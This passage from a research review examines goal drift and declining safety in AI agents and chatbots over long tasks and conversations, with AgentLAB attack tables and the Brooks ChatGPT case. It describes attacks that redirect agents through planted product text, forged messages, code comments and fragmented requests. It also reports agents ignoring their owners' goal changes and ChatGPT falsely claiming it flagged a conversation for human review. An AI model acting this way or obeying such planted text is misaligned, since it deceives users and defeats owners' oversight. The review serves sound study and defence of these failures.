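Ha and colleagues' system, MemGuard, stores general facts, past events and procedures separately, so that one friend's good experience with a drug doesn't turn into general medical advice. On HaluMem, a benchmark for invented memories, 89.5% of the entries MemGuard extracted were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best rival. Part of that gain came from using different models. When MemGuard used GPT-4o (2024), as its rivals had, it scored 74.5% in a test on a fifth of the data.

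On another benchmark, separation alone lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after the researchers added links between related entries and a step that chooses which stores to search. Writing ten entries took 17.8 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for a rival system called MemOS.

#### Attackers who adapt

None of these studies tested a remedy against an attacker who adapts to it. ConsistencyGate and MemGuard were tested without an attacker, and Dash and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. Kwon says his defences would not withstand an adaptive attacker, who could write a confident lie. Yang and colleagues used an adaptive attacker, but only against memory systems with no added defences. An obvious next experiment would be to run the same attacker against each remedy. ConsistencyGate might fail even against an attacker who doesn't adapt, because it checks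 whether the source supports the entry, and a source the attacker wrote will fully support it.

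## Gradual goal drift in agents

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned objective over a long task. A drifting agent stops doing what its user asked for, but it may do nothing that a safety filter would flag as harmful.

Suppose an office manager tells a shopping agent to restock the supply cupboard every week and always to buy the cheapest suitable item. Two months later, the agent is buying one brand of pens at three times the lowest price. This could have happened in three quite different ways:

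- Nobody interfered. The brand was the cheapest for the first few weeks, and the agent kept ordering it because its transcript was full of earlier orders for it.
- Something the agent read changed its behaviour. Product pages praised the brand on every visit, or claimed that the customer now preferred it.
- The manager wrote in week five that the cheap pens leaked, and asked for the better brand.

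In the third case, the agent should switch from the cheapest pens to the brand. An investigator can't tell the three cases apart from the orders alone, and has to find out who gave the agent its reason and whether that person had the authority to change the objective. An attacker can exploit this by writing product text that looks like a message from the customer.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift more narrowly, as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, a checking agent in a team might reject answers that already meet the task's requirements because its job is to block anything doubtful. This definition doesn't obviously cover an agent that adopts a new goal from a web page, so the broader definition is more useful for studying attacks.

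### The step at which the objective changed

Suppose the shopping agent reads a review in week three that says the brand's pens last longer. In week four it adds the brand's name to its search. The brand is still the cheapest in week five, but in week six its price rises above a rival's and the agent buys it anyway. This is the first wrong purchase, but the search had excluded other brands since week four, and the review may have changed the agent's objective even earlier. Until the price rose, buying the cheapest pens and buying the brand's pens led to the same order, so no one could have told from the orders which objective the agent was following.

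To find where the agent's objective changed, one could give it the transcript through each step and ask it to choose from a fixed list of plainly described pens, on which the brand is not the cheapest. The objective changed at the first step after which the agent picks the brand.

The order of preferences in a request can change the goal an agent pursues. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) in *CAVEAT*, a benchmark of simulated online shops. They gave it requests with two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life in a laptop, and varied which came first. In 86 of 100 runs, the agent bought the laptop that was best on the first preference among those it had inspected. Agents in the study often restated the customer's preferences correctly, then applied a priority that nobody had given them when they compared products. The researchers call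 this objective drift, although it doesn't require a long task.

Software can also change the objective between two steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes how compressing a transcript to save space can silently erase constraints from the start of the task. Constraints are easily lost this way because they may not come up again until the agent violates them. If a summary keeps "order pens" but drops "cheapest", the agent can follow its remaining instructions exactly and still buy the wrong pens.

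### Fading instructions in early chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that chatbots could stop following much simpler instructions. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To test a copy at a given round, they took the conversation up to that point, replaced the last message with a standard question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B (2023) followed its own instructions less as the rounds went on and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

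The researchers suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt. In one component of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped after its partner's next message. They tried to reverse the drop by raising the share from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its instructions more closely, but its score on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. Repeating the system prompt worked about as well, and better late in the conversation, but it took up space in the context window.

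These results suggest that fading attention contributed to the problem in 2023 models. They provide little evidence about whether a current agent will abandon a goal, which differs from forgetting an instruction to write in French.

### The stock-trading experiments

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, designed a task in which an agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. A different group of stocks suits each goal, so nearly every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

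The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run that had no competing goal. If the agent invests a share φ_b of its available money in the right stocks in the baseline run and φ_e in the test run, then:

Drift through action = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if φ_e is larger

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which is the agent's failure to sell stocks that don't suit its goal. The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

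Only one of this study's three test settings was free of outside pressure, although people often cite the study as evidence of drift without an attacker. In that setting, the agent pursued profit for a time as a means to an end, then had to return to cutting emissions once the fund met a condition such as a target size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. It never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, some of which also included pressure. All the models were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

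Some of these failures may be missed signals rather than drift. The agent had to use a tool to notice that the profit phase was over, and a weak model could fail to notice while still intending to cut emissions. The researchers also asked agents to state their goal after runs that combined the profit phase with outside pressure. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its assignment in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers are hard to explain as a missed signal.

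In another setting, the agent had one of two goals, making a profit or cutting emissions, for 30 quarters. During that time it received emails and news articles with arguments for the other goal, but none ordered it to switch. When the goal was profit and the system prompt only stated it, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models drifted most. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a blunt instruction to the prompt to pursue the goal and nothing else nearly eliminated the drift.

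Arike and colleagues then tested whether length alone caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, similar to the neutral filler needed to interpret a setup effect. Drift was far lower on almost every measure. Next they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They conclude that agents mainly copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also gets a high drift score without adopting another goal.

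### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. None drifted beyond minor fluctuations under 30 quarters of pressure. The study used a more explicit prompt than the original, but that can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o mini still drifted with it.

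The newer models did much worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. The researchers let GPT-4o mini run for 30 quarters, then gave its transcript to another model, which ran for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved further from the assigned goal. Reasoning helped, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

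This comes fairly close to measuring a setup effect, since the same model with the same goal behaves differently after a different history. However, the new model also inherits a portfolio full of stocks that don't fit its goal, and the study counts it as drifting until it sells them. In a related test with a temporary goal, most models put new money into stocks that fit the goal but kept the old ones. Some of the measured drift may therefore be a failure to sell existing holdings.

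A company could create this situation by accident if it had a cheap model start a job and a better one finish it. An attacker might also create it by forging earlier messages.

Menon and colleagues also tested a legitimate change of instructions. After 15 quarters, they changed the goal in the system prompt from making a profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with reasoning usually did too. This failure is as worrying as drift, because an agent that ignores its owner's corrections is hard to control even if no outsider can influence it.

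#### Drift towards better behaviour

In Menon and colleagues' second simulation, the agent ordered the queue in an emergency room. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but it was pressured to put the sickest first, so most people would prefer an agent that drifted. Most of the newer models resisted the pressure, and only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably after taking over from a model under pressure.

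Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied this more directly. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. They ran each condition ten times, on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 (all 2025).

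When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. When another rule required it to export user records without making them anonymous, comments about privacy took it from never breaking the rule to nearly always breaking it. Arguments against rules that protected security or privacy mostly failed. Grok was the exception, and comments about the value of complete data led it to stop making records anonymous.

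The rate of violations sometimes rose without any comments. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly broke a rule that required them to put test passwords directly into the code. A second check by a language model found no sign that they broke it intentionally, so the cause was probably poor instruction-following rather than a new aim.

The agents' willingness to drift towards security is also a risk, because an attacker who can add a comment to the code could invent a security problem to stop the agent from following a legitimate instruction. But some of the comments looked like notices from colleagues or the legal department, and a human programmer who read one would at least stop and ask about it. The comment alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent is responding to manipulation or to a real change of policy.

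### AgentLAB

The largest set of results on deliberately induced drift comes from a benchmark published in February 2026. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, assembled 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including workplaces and an online shop. They cover five attack types:

- In intent hijacking, a hostile user persuades the agent over several turns to carry out a harmful task.
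- In tool chaining, a hostile user divides the harmful task into tool calls that look harmless individually.
- In objective drifting, text in the environment shifts the agent from the user's objective to another one.
- In task injection, text in the environment adds a harmful task alongside the user's.
- In memory poisoning, which the previous section covered, planted entries influence later sessions.

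One language model plans each attack, a second writes the text and revises it in response to the agent's actions, and a third judges whether the attack worked. The table gives success rates in percent, with the last column showing those for a standard injection that makes its demand in a single message.

| Agent's model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | One-shot injection |
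|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (2025) | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 | 2.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 | 0.0 |

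*AgentLAB* also gives an overall rate for each model. The overall rate for GPT-5.1 is 69.9%, but its five separate figures average 60.2%, so the separate figures are the ones to use. The overall rates for the other five models match the averages of their separate figures.

#### A more expensive T-shirt

Jiang and colleagues describe a drifting attack on a shopping agent that had to find a quick-drying T-shirt in a certain size and colour for as little money as possible. On a clean site, the agent bought one for $13.71. On a site with seven planted passages in the search results and on a product page, it made the same search and saw the same $13.71 price, but bought a "Pro" version for $49.99.

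The objective therefore seems to have changed after the agent read the search results and before it placed the order, but it may not have changed at all. One planted passage said that premium shirts last much longer. If the agent believed this, it could have decided that the expensive shirt was cheaper in the long run. The attack would then have given the agent a false belief without changing its goal. Asking the agent, right after the purchase, to choose between two plain shirts at different prices would help to distinguish these explanations.

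It is also unclear how gradual the attack is. Jiang and colleagues describe the passages as harmless alone and powerful together. But their techniques include false clarifications from the user and text that directly cancels the instruction to save money. Either could redirect an agent in one step, and the published rates don't separate these cases from the subtler ones.

The one-shot comparison covers only task injection, so it doesn't settle the question. GPT-5.1 was about ten times as vulnerable to the long attack as to the single message (21.5% against 2.08%), while Gemini 3 Flash was barely more vulnerable and Claude resisted both completely. The long attack also adapts its text to the agent's behavior, so the extra turns aren't its only advantage.

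#### What the defences reveal

Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against each attack. For the attacks by hostile users, they added a safety reminder to the system prompt or screened the user's messages with Llama Guard, a classifier. For the other three, they repeated the user's request at every round or used a detector for malicious instructions in tool results. Each table cell gives the success rate in percent with the first defence, then with the second.

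| Agent's model | Intent hijacking: reminder / Llama Guard | Tool chaining: reminder / Llama Guard | Objective drifting: repetition / detector | Task injection: repetition / detector | Memory poisoning: repetition / detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 41.4 / 73.3 | 81.5 / 48.2 | 69.0 / 25.3 | 95.1 / 6.9 | 32.4 / 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.1 / 50.0 | 76.0 / 66.5 | 37.9 / 19.8 | 68.1 / 35.4 | 24.3 / 30.9 |
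| GPT-4o | 39.3 / 71.0 | 82.4 / 64.7 | 51.7 / 13.3 | 66.7 / 12.7 | 56.8 / 31.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.7 / 55.4 | 75.7 / 48.6 | 31.0 / 7.8 | 20.8 / 2.8 | 27.0 / 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3 / 46.4 | 61.2 / 49.0 | 10.3 / 15.8 | 31.9 / 13.8 | 43.2 / 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9 / 24.7 | 57.9 / 46.7 | 0.0 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.1 / 32.7 |

Repeating the original request reduced drift from 73.7% to 31.0% on GPT-5.1, but only from 92.2% to 69.0% on Qwen-3. Since repetition did not stop the attack, agents were not drifting only because they had lost track of the request. Some may have drifted because the page claimed that the user had changed it.

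The detector did better, cutting drift on GPT-5.1 to 7.8%. This weakens the claim that the passages look benign individually, because a program that looks for malicious instructions probably couldn't have stopped nine-tenths of the successful attacks if most of them had read like ordinary product descriptions. The detector made no difference on Gemini and Claude, possibly because the few attacks that worked on them were the subtle ones. The table doesn't include how often the detector blocked harmless pages, which would affect a shop's customers.

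The drifting rates may also come from small samples. Those for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 exactly match 1, 3 and 14 successes in 19 cases, while all six rates with repetition fit a total of 29 cases. If these totals are right, the rates with and without repetition come from different sets of cases, and the reductions are only approximate.

### Shops that steer without attacking

A shop can also influence an agent without planting instructions or lying. *CAVEAT* compared two versions of the same simulated shops, with identical products, prices and request. One version used eight common commercial techniques, such as sponsored listings, limited-stock warnings and charges that appear late in the purchase. Across five model families, agents bought the best product for the customer in 78.6% of runs in the plain version and 17.3% in the commercial one.

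In most of these failures, the agent's objective hadn't changed. In the hardest tasks, where the best product was one of 2,112, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90% of runs in the plain version but in none of the 50 runs in the commercial version, where it always stopped at the first of 88 pages of results. When the researchers had the agent first write down the customer's request in a fixed form, success rose only to 6.7%. A tool that helped it check whether it had searched enough raised success to 66.7%, and the two together raised it to 80%. An agent that overpays may still be trying to find the cheapest item but have stopped searching too early, so comparing prices alone can overstate drift.

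### Whether long tasks make drift inevitable

One could read these studies as evidence that every agent will lose its goal if the task goes on long enough. Arike and colleagues found some drift in every model they tested, and more after longer temporary phases. Menon and colleagues also found more drift after longer phases in most newer models, comparing 32 quarters with 16.

The gaps between models are strong evidence that task length alone does not cause drift. In *AgentLAB*, the same kind of attack diverted Qwen-3 in 92.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.3%. Even if the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude come from only 19 cases each, the plausible ranges are roughly 49% to 91% for GPT-5.1 and 0% to 26% for Claude, so that difference isn't just chance, though the difference between Gemini and Claude could be. The experiment with meaningless filler also suggests that the transcript's content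 matters more than its length.

An agent with a low failure rate can still fail over a long run. If an attack has a 5.3% chance of diverting each purchase and the purchases are independent, the agent is more likely than not to make at least one wrong purchase in 13. The tests are also short. Arike and colleagues' longest runs were a little over 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what some recent models can process at once, and nobody has shown that an agent that resists drift for 64 simulated quarters would do so for a thousand.

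A model that resists one cause of drift may still be vulnerable to another. GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, where the main danger was another model's bad example, but text on shopping pages diverted it in 73.7% of *AgentLAB*'s cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always ignored the shopping pages but often failed to recover from the bad example. A company would have to test its agent against the particular influences it will meet at work to know whether it will keep to its objective.

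## How safety behaviour changes over long conversations

A long session can affect a model's safety as well as its objective. A chatbot may refuse a request in the first minute and grant it in the third hour. People often say that its safeguards have worn down, which could mean any of three things. The model may become less safe as its context grows, even if the added text is a novel unrelated to the request. It may become less safe as the number of turns grows, even if the turns are short and harmless. Or it may give in to a user who keeps pursuing the same harmful aim.

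In ordinary use, transcript length and the number of turns increase together, because a user who argues for fifty turns also adds thousands of words. If length causes the problem, a developer could shorten the transcript; if the number of turns does, they could periodically start a new session. Neither remedy would do much about a user who starts arguing again.

### Fifty-one replies under pressure

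Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models with public weights under sustained pressure: Llama 3.2 3B (2024), GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and Gemma 4 26B (2026). Each conversation opened with one of two fixed requests, for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing for the answer. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

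The researchers measure conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the user's follow-ups are at even depths. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message, so each conversation branched at every step and produced 2,048 different sixth replies. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched exchanges per model and request to depth 101. The table shows the safe-response rate, the share of replies at a given depth that Llama Guard labelled safe.

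| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The rates of safe replies fell from 85–100% at first to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The starting rates are rough because each run of the short experiment produced only two first replies, or 20 for each row of the table. The paper gives identical starting rates for the long experiment. If 17 of 20 replies were safe, the true rate could be from about 62% to 97%. Even 62% is far above Gemma's final 15%, so sampling error can't explain the decline.

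Between two-thirds and three-quarters of each fall in the rate came by the sixth reply, and after that the rate fell by about half a percentage point per reply or less. A one-turn safety test would have missed the problem in these models, but a six-turn test would have caught most of it.

#### Whether the models weakened

The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures include both new failures and earlier ones that had not ended. Suppose a model has a constant 14% chance of giving an unsafe reply after a safe one, and a constant 9% chance of giving a safe reply after an unsafe one. Its safe-response rate would fall from 100% to about 56% at the sixth reply and 39% at the fifty-first. GPT-OSS-20B's actual rates for the weapon request were 55% and 38%.

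A model that stays unsafe for a while after it fails could therefore produce nearly the same figures without becoming any easier to break as the conversation goes on. Two matching points don't prove that this happened. If the chances of failing and recovering were constant, the rate would level off after about 15 replies, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a slow, continuing decline. The paper doesn't report the risk of a first failure at each turn, which would help settle the question.

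In the plotted conversations, the model's replies kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became milder, which is another reason to think that the history matters. After depth 30 or 40, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of the user's messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation. If a model responded only to the latest message, its replies should have improved.

Salmani and Lewis are cautious about this argument, because a follow-up that is harmless by itself, such as "Please continue", can still serve the original aim. The judge could also have caused part of the divergence, if seeing a harmful conversation made it more likely to rate the replies as harmful. The paper mentions a comparison of scores with and without the earlier conversation but gives no results from it.

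The experiment has other limits. One automatic judge scored everything, with no human check, and it may have been too strict about medical replies that a doctor would consider reasonable. Two requests are too few to show how common the decline is. Because each model played its own user, a more capable model also faced a more capable opponent, which makes the three models hard to compare. None of them was a commercial system with its own filters. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline, since the turns, the text and the model's own concessions accumulated together.

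### Long text without an argument

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text alone, without an argument, weakens a model acting as an agent. It added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark that STING also used. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on a related subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The study tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast, all from 2025.

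Refusal rates could rise or fall as the context grew. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives its final rate as about 10%, but the main text says the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then much more near the limit of its context window.

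The agents also became much worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok's fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, even though its context window is supposed to hold two million.

This makes the refusal rates hard to interpret. Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but by then it couldn't complete even the harmless tasks, so it was hardly more dangerous. GPT-4.1 nano refused more often, but Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training triggered some of these refusals. A confused agent may decline a task because it can no longer identify what it was asked to do.

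Padding also harmed performance less when it came before the task than after it, at least on the two models compared. A request late in a long conversation has most of the text before it, so the results with padding after the task probably overstate how much an ordinary long chat would harm performance. The study provides good evidence that long text makes agents unreliable, but weak evidence that it makes them more willing to do harm.

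#### Harmful aims in scattered pieces

Length might matter more when the harmful aim is harder to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested this on 15 models from 2024 and 2025. They presented each of 100 harmful requests in four versions. One stated the whole request. The other three split it into two to four fragments, none of which gave the full request, so the model had to combine them to answer a neutral question. They tested each version alone and also hidden in 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of text from books. A language-model judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as unsafe.

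| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% safe | 96% safe | 95% safe |
| In fragments | 55% safe | 43% safe | 42% safe |

Dividing the request lowered the average by 45 points with no added text. Adding 64,000 tokens of text lowered it by another 13 points, nearly all within the first 16,000 tokens. Length therefore had much less effect than dividing the request, which required the model to infer the aim.

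Individual models differed widely from the averages. On fragmented requests, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% safe with no added text to 40% with 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next rose from 44% to 60%. Results were generally good for requests stated in full, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55%.

Fu and colleagues checked whether the models were losing track of the fragments in the long text. They gave GPT-OSS-20B harmless aims in the same fragmented form, and it reconstructed at least 95% of them correctly at 64,000 tokens. At that length, it responded safely to only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones. It could apparently work out what the text was asking for, but often failed to refuse when the aim was harmful.

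More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B safer. At 64,000 tokens, it responded safely to 12% of fragmented requests with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, most low-effort failures involved no recognition that the combined aim was harmful.

Extra safety training also helped, but it made the model much less useful. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (2025) was safe on 34.2% of fragmented requests, while two safety-trained versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1, were safe on 82.3% and 55.0%. On a separate test of harmless requests, however, the original wrongly refused 1.6%, SafePATH 41.2% and STAR-1 36.4%. These refusal rates show the effect of making a model more cautious, not the effect of long text.

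The idea that long inputs can weaken safety goes back at least to many-shot jailbreaking, a 2024 attack that fills a prompt with examples of harmful compliance and works better with more examples. According to Fu and colleagues, later work suggested that length itself plays a part, because harmless or meaningless repetition could also help an attack. The modest loss of safety in their own experiment fits this explanation, but the rising refusal rate of GPT-4.1 nano does not.

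#### The missing test of turns

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of turns. Hadeliya's and Fu's teams added text but no conversation, while Salmani and Lewis added turns that also contained pressure. The 2024 study of chatbots that gradually stopped following their system prompts comes closest, but it measured obedience to simple instructions rather than refusal of harmful requests.

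Until someone tests it directly, the claim that safety declines with each turn is mostly an inference from experiments that changed several things together. A direct test would present the same harmless material either in one long message or over fifty exchanges, then end with the same harmful request. If the model failed more often after the fifty exchanges, that would suggest the number of turns itself matters.

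### Long conversations with no attacker

OpenAI has acknowledged that safety can decline even when the user isn't trying to break anything. It published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in August 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a teenage user's suicide. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (2025), OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as an exchange grows. A model might correctly direct someone to a crisis line at first, then give an answer that breaks the company's rules after many messages over a long period.

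OpenAI had little to gain by inventing this problem, so the statement is fairly strong evidence that the decline happens in practice. But it doesn't give a rate or separate the effect of more text from the effect of more turns. Repeated pressure is also hard to rule out as a cause, because a distressed person may return to the same subject many times without meaning to pressure the model.

OpenAI has since reported improvements. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models maintained over 95% "reliability" in long conversations the company had chosen as likely to cause failures. It also stated that the 3 October version of GPT-5 held up better over long conversations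 about self-harm.

OpenAI designed and scored this test, and didn't specify in the announcement how long the conversations were. The 95% figure also depends on whose standard the judge applied, because mental health clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%. The test must differ from the one in October, because a rate already above 95% can't rise by half.

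The 2026 update also addresses requests that look ordinary alone but become alarming after earlier signs of distress. A model fails on these if it gives too little weight to the history, even if its answer would have been proper in a new conversation. The 2025 statement concerns a different problem, in which the model gives an answer it should never have given. Making a model rely less on earlier turns might help it resist a harmful history, but would also make it miss more warning signs.

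#### A million words with ChatGPT

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed Allan Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. It also treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

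When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the matter, and later said it had marked the conversation for human review. Neither claim was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't trigger such a review or see whether automatic flags existed.

The case shows how badly a real conversation can go without an attacker. It doesn't show how much of the failure came from the conversation's length, because there is no short conversation to compare it with. ChatGPT might have made the same false promise about reporting at the start of a new chat, which Adler or anyone else could have tested at the time. Brooks's case is also known because it went so badly, so his transcripts can't indicate how often long conversations go wrong.

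Brooks's million-word conversation with ChatGPT was roughly 1.3 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once in 2025. At any moment, it was working from only part of the month of shared discovery that Brooks remembered.

### Why safety might decline

#### Diluted attention

To divide its attention, a language model gives each earlier token a score s, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

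Share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Attention shares add up to 1, so each new token shrinks the shares of the old ones. If all tokens had the same score, a 500-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a 5,000-token transcript and 0.5% in a 100,000-token one. But models learn to give relevant text higher scores. If each system prompt token scored 5 points more than the rest, its weight would be about 148 times as large, and the prompt's share would fall only from 94% to 43% between the same two transcript lengths.

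Attention dilution is real, but its size depends on what the model was trained to attend to. The best evidence is a 2024 experiment in which increasing the share of attention given to system prompts made an old Llama model follow them better. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that padding after a task did more damage because it separated the task from the agent's work.

Losing track of earlier text is a weaker explanation for lost refusals. Developers train refusal into a model's weights, so it doesn't depend on an instruction at the top of the transcript. The model still has to notice the harmful request, but in Salmani and Lewis's conversations the simulated user kept bringing up the harmful aim. Fu and colleagues found that most models noticed a harmful request stated in full, even among 64,000 tokens of other text.

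#### Imitation of earlier replies

A model may also continue in the manner of its own earlier replies, as the escalation experiments with planted replies suggested.

A model's imitation of its own replies explains why failures continue better than it explains why they start. Almost every conversation in Salmani and Lewis's tests began with a safe reply, so a model that only copied itself should have stayed safe. Something else must cause the first bad reply, perhaps the user's persistence or the ordinary risk of failing on any turn. After that, imitation fits the results well, including the continued decline while the user's messages became milder.

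#### Persona drift

Developers train a chat model to behave as a particular character, usually a helpful and careful assistant. Persona drift is movement away from that character during a conversation. In January 2026, Anthropic published work identifying what it calls the Assistant Axis, a direction in the internal activity of several open-weight models that tracks how close they are to the assistant character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when helping with code but drifted when users described emotional distress or pressed them to reflect on their own nature.

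If that result holds for other models, a hundred turns about a spreadsheet may be safer than twenty about whether the model is conscious. The number of turns would then be a poor measure of risk. The result also suggests a tentative explanation for the Brooks case. It is tentative because nobody outside OpenAI can measure the internal activity of the ChatGPT model he used.

#### The tipping-point formula

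Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula for when a model switches from desirable to undesirable output. The journal *Patterns* published their work in October 2026. Their first version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), presented the switch as a sudden effect deep into a response. ScienceBlog's *Physics Breakthrough Reveals Why AI Systems Can Suddenly Turn On You* (2025) quotes their explanation that attention spreads "increasingly thinly" over a growing run of good output.

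Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give a more general version. They treat the whole model as one attention unit. Each piece of content is a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position on a kind of map of meanings. B stands for desirable content, D for undesirable content and Pᵢ for each item in the conversation so far. The dot product P·B is a number that tends to be larger when P and B point in similar directions. The model produces n* desirable outputs before it switches:

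n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

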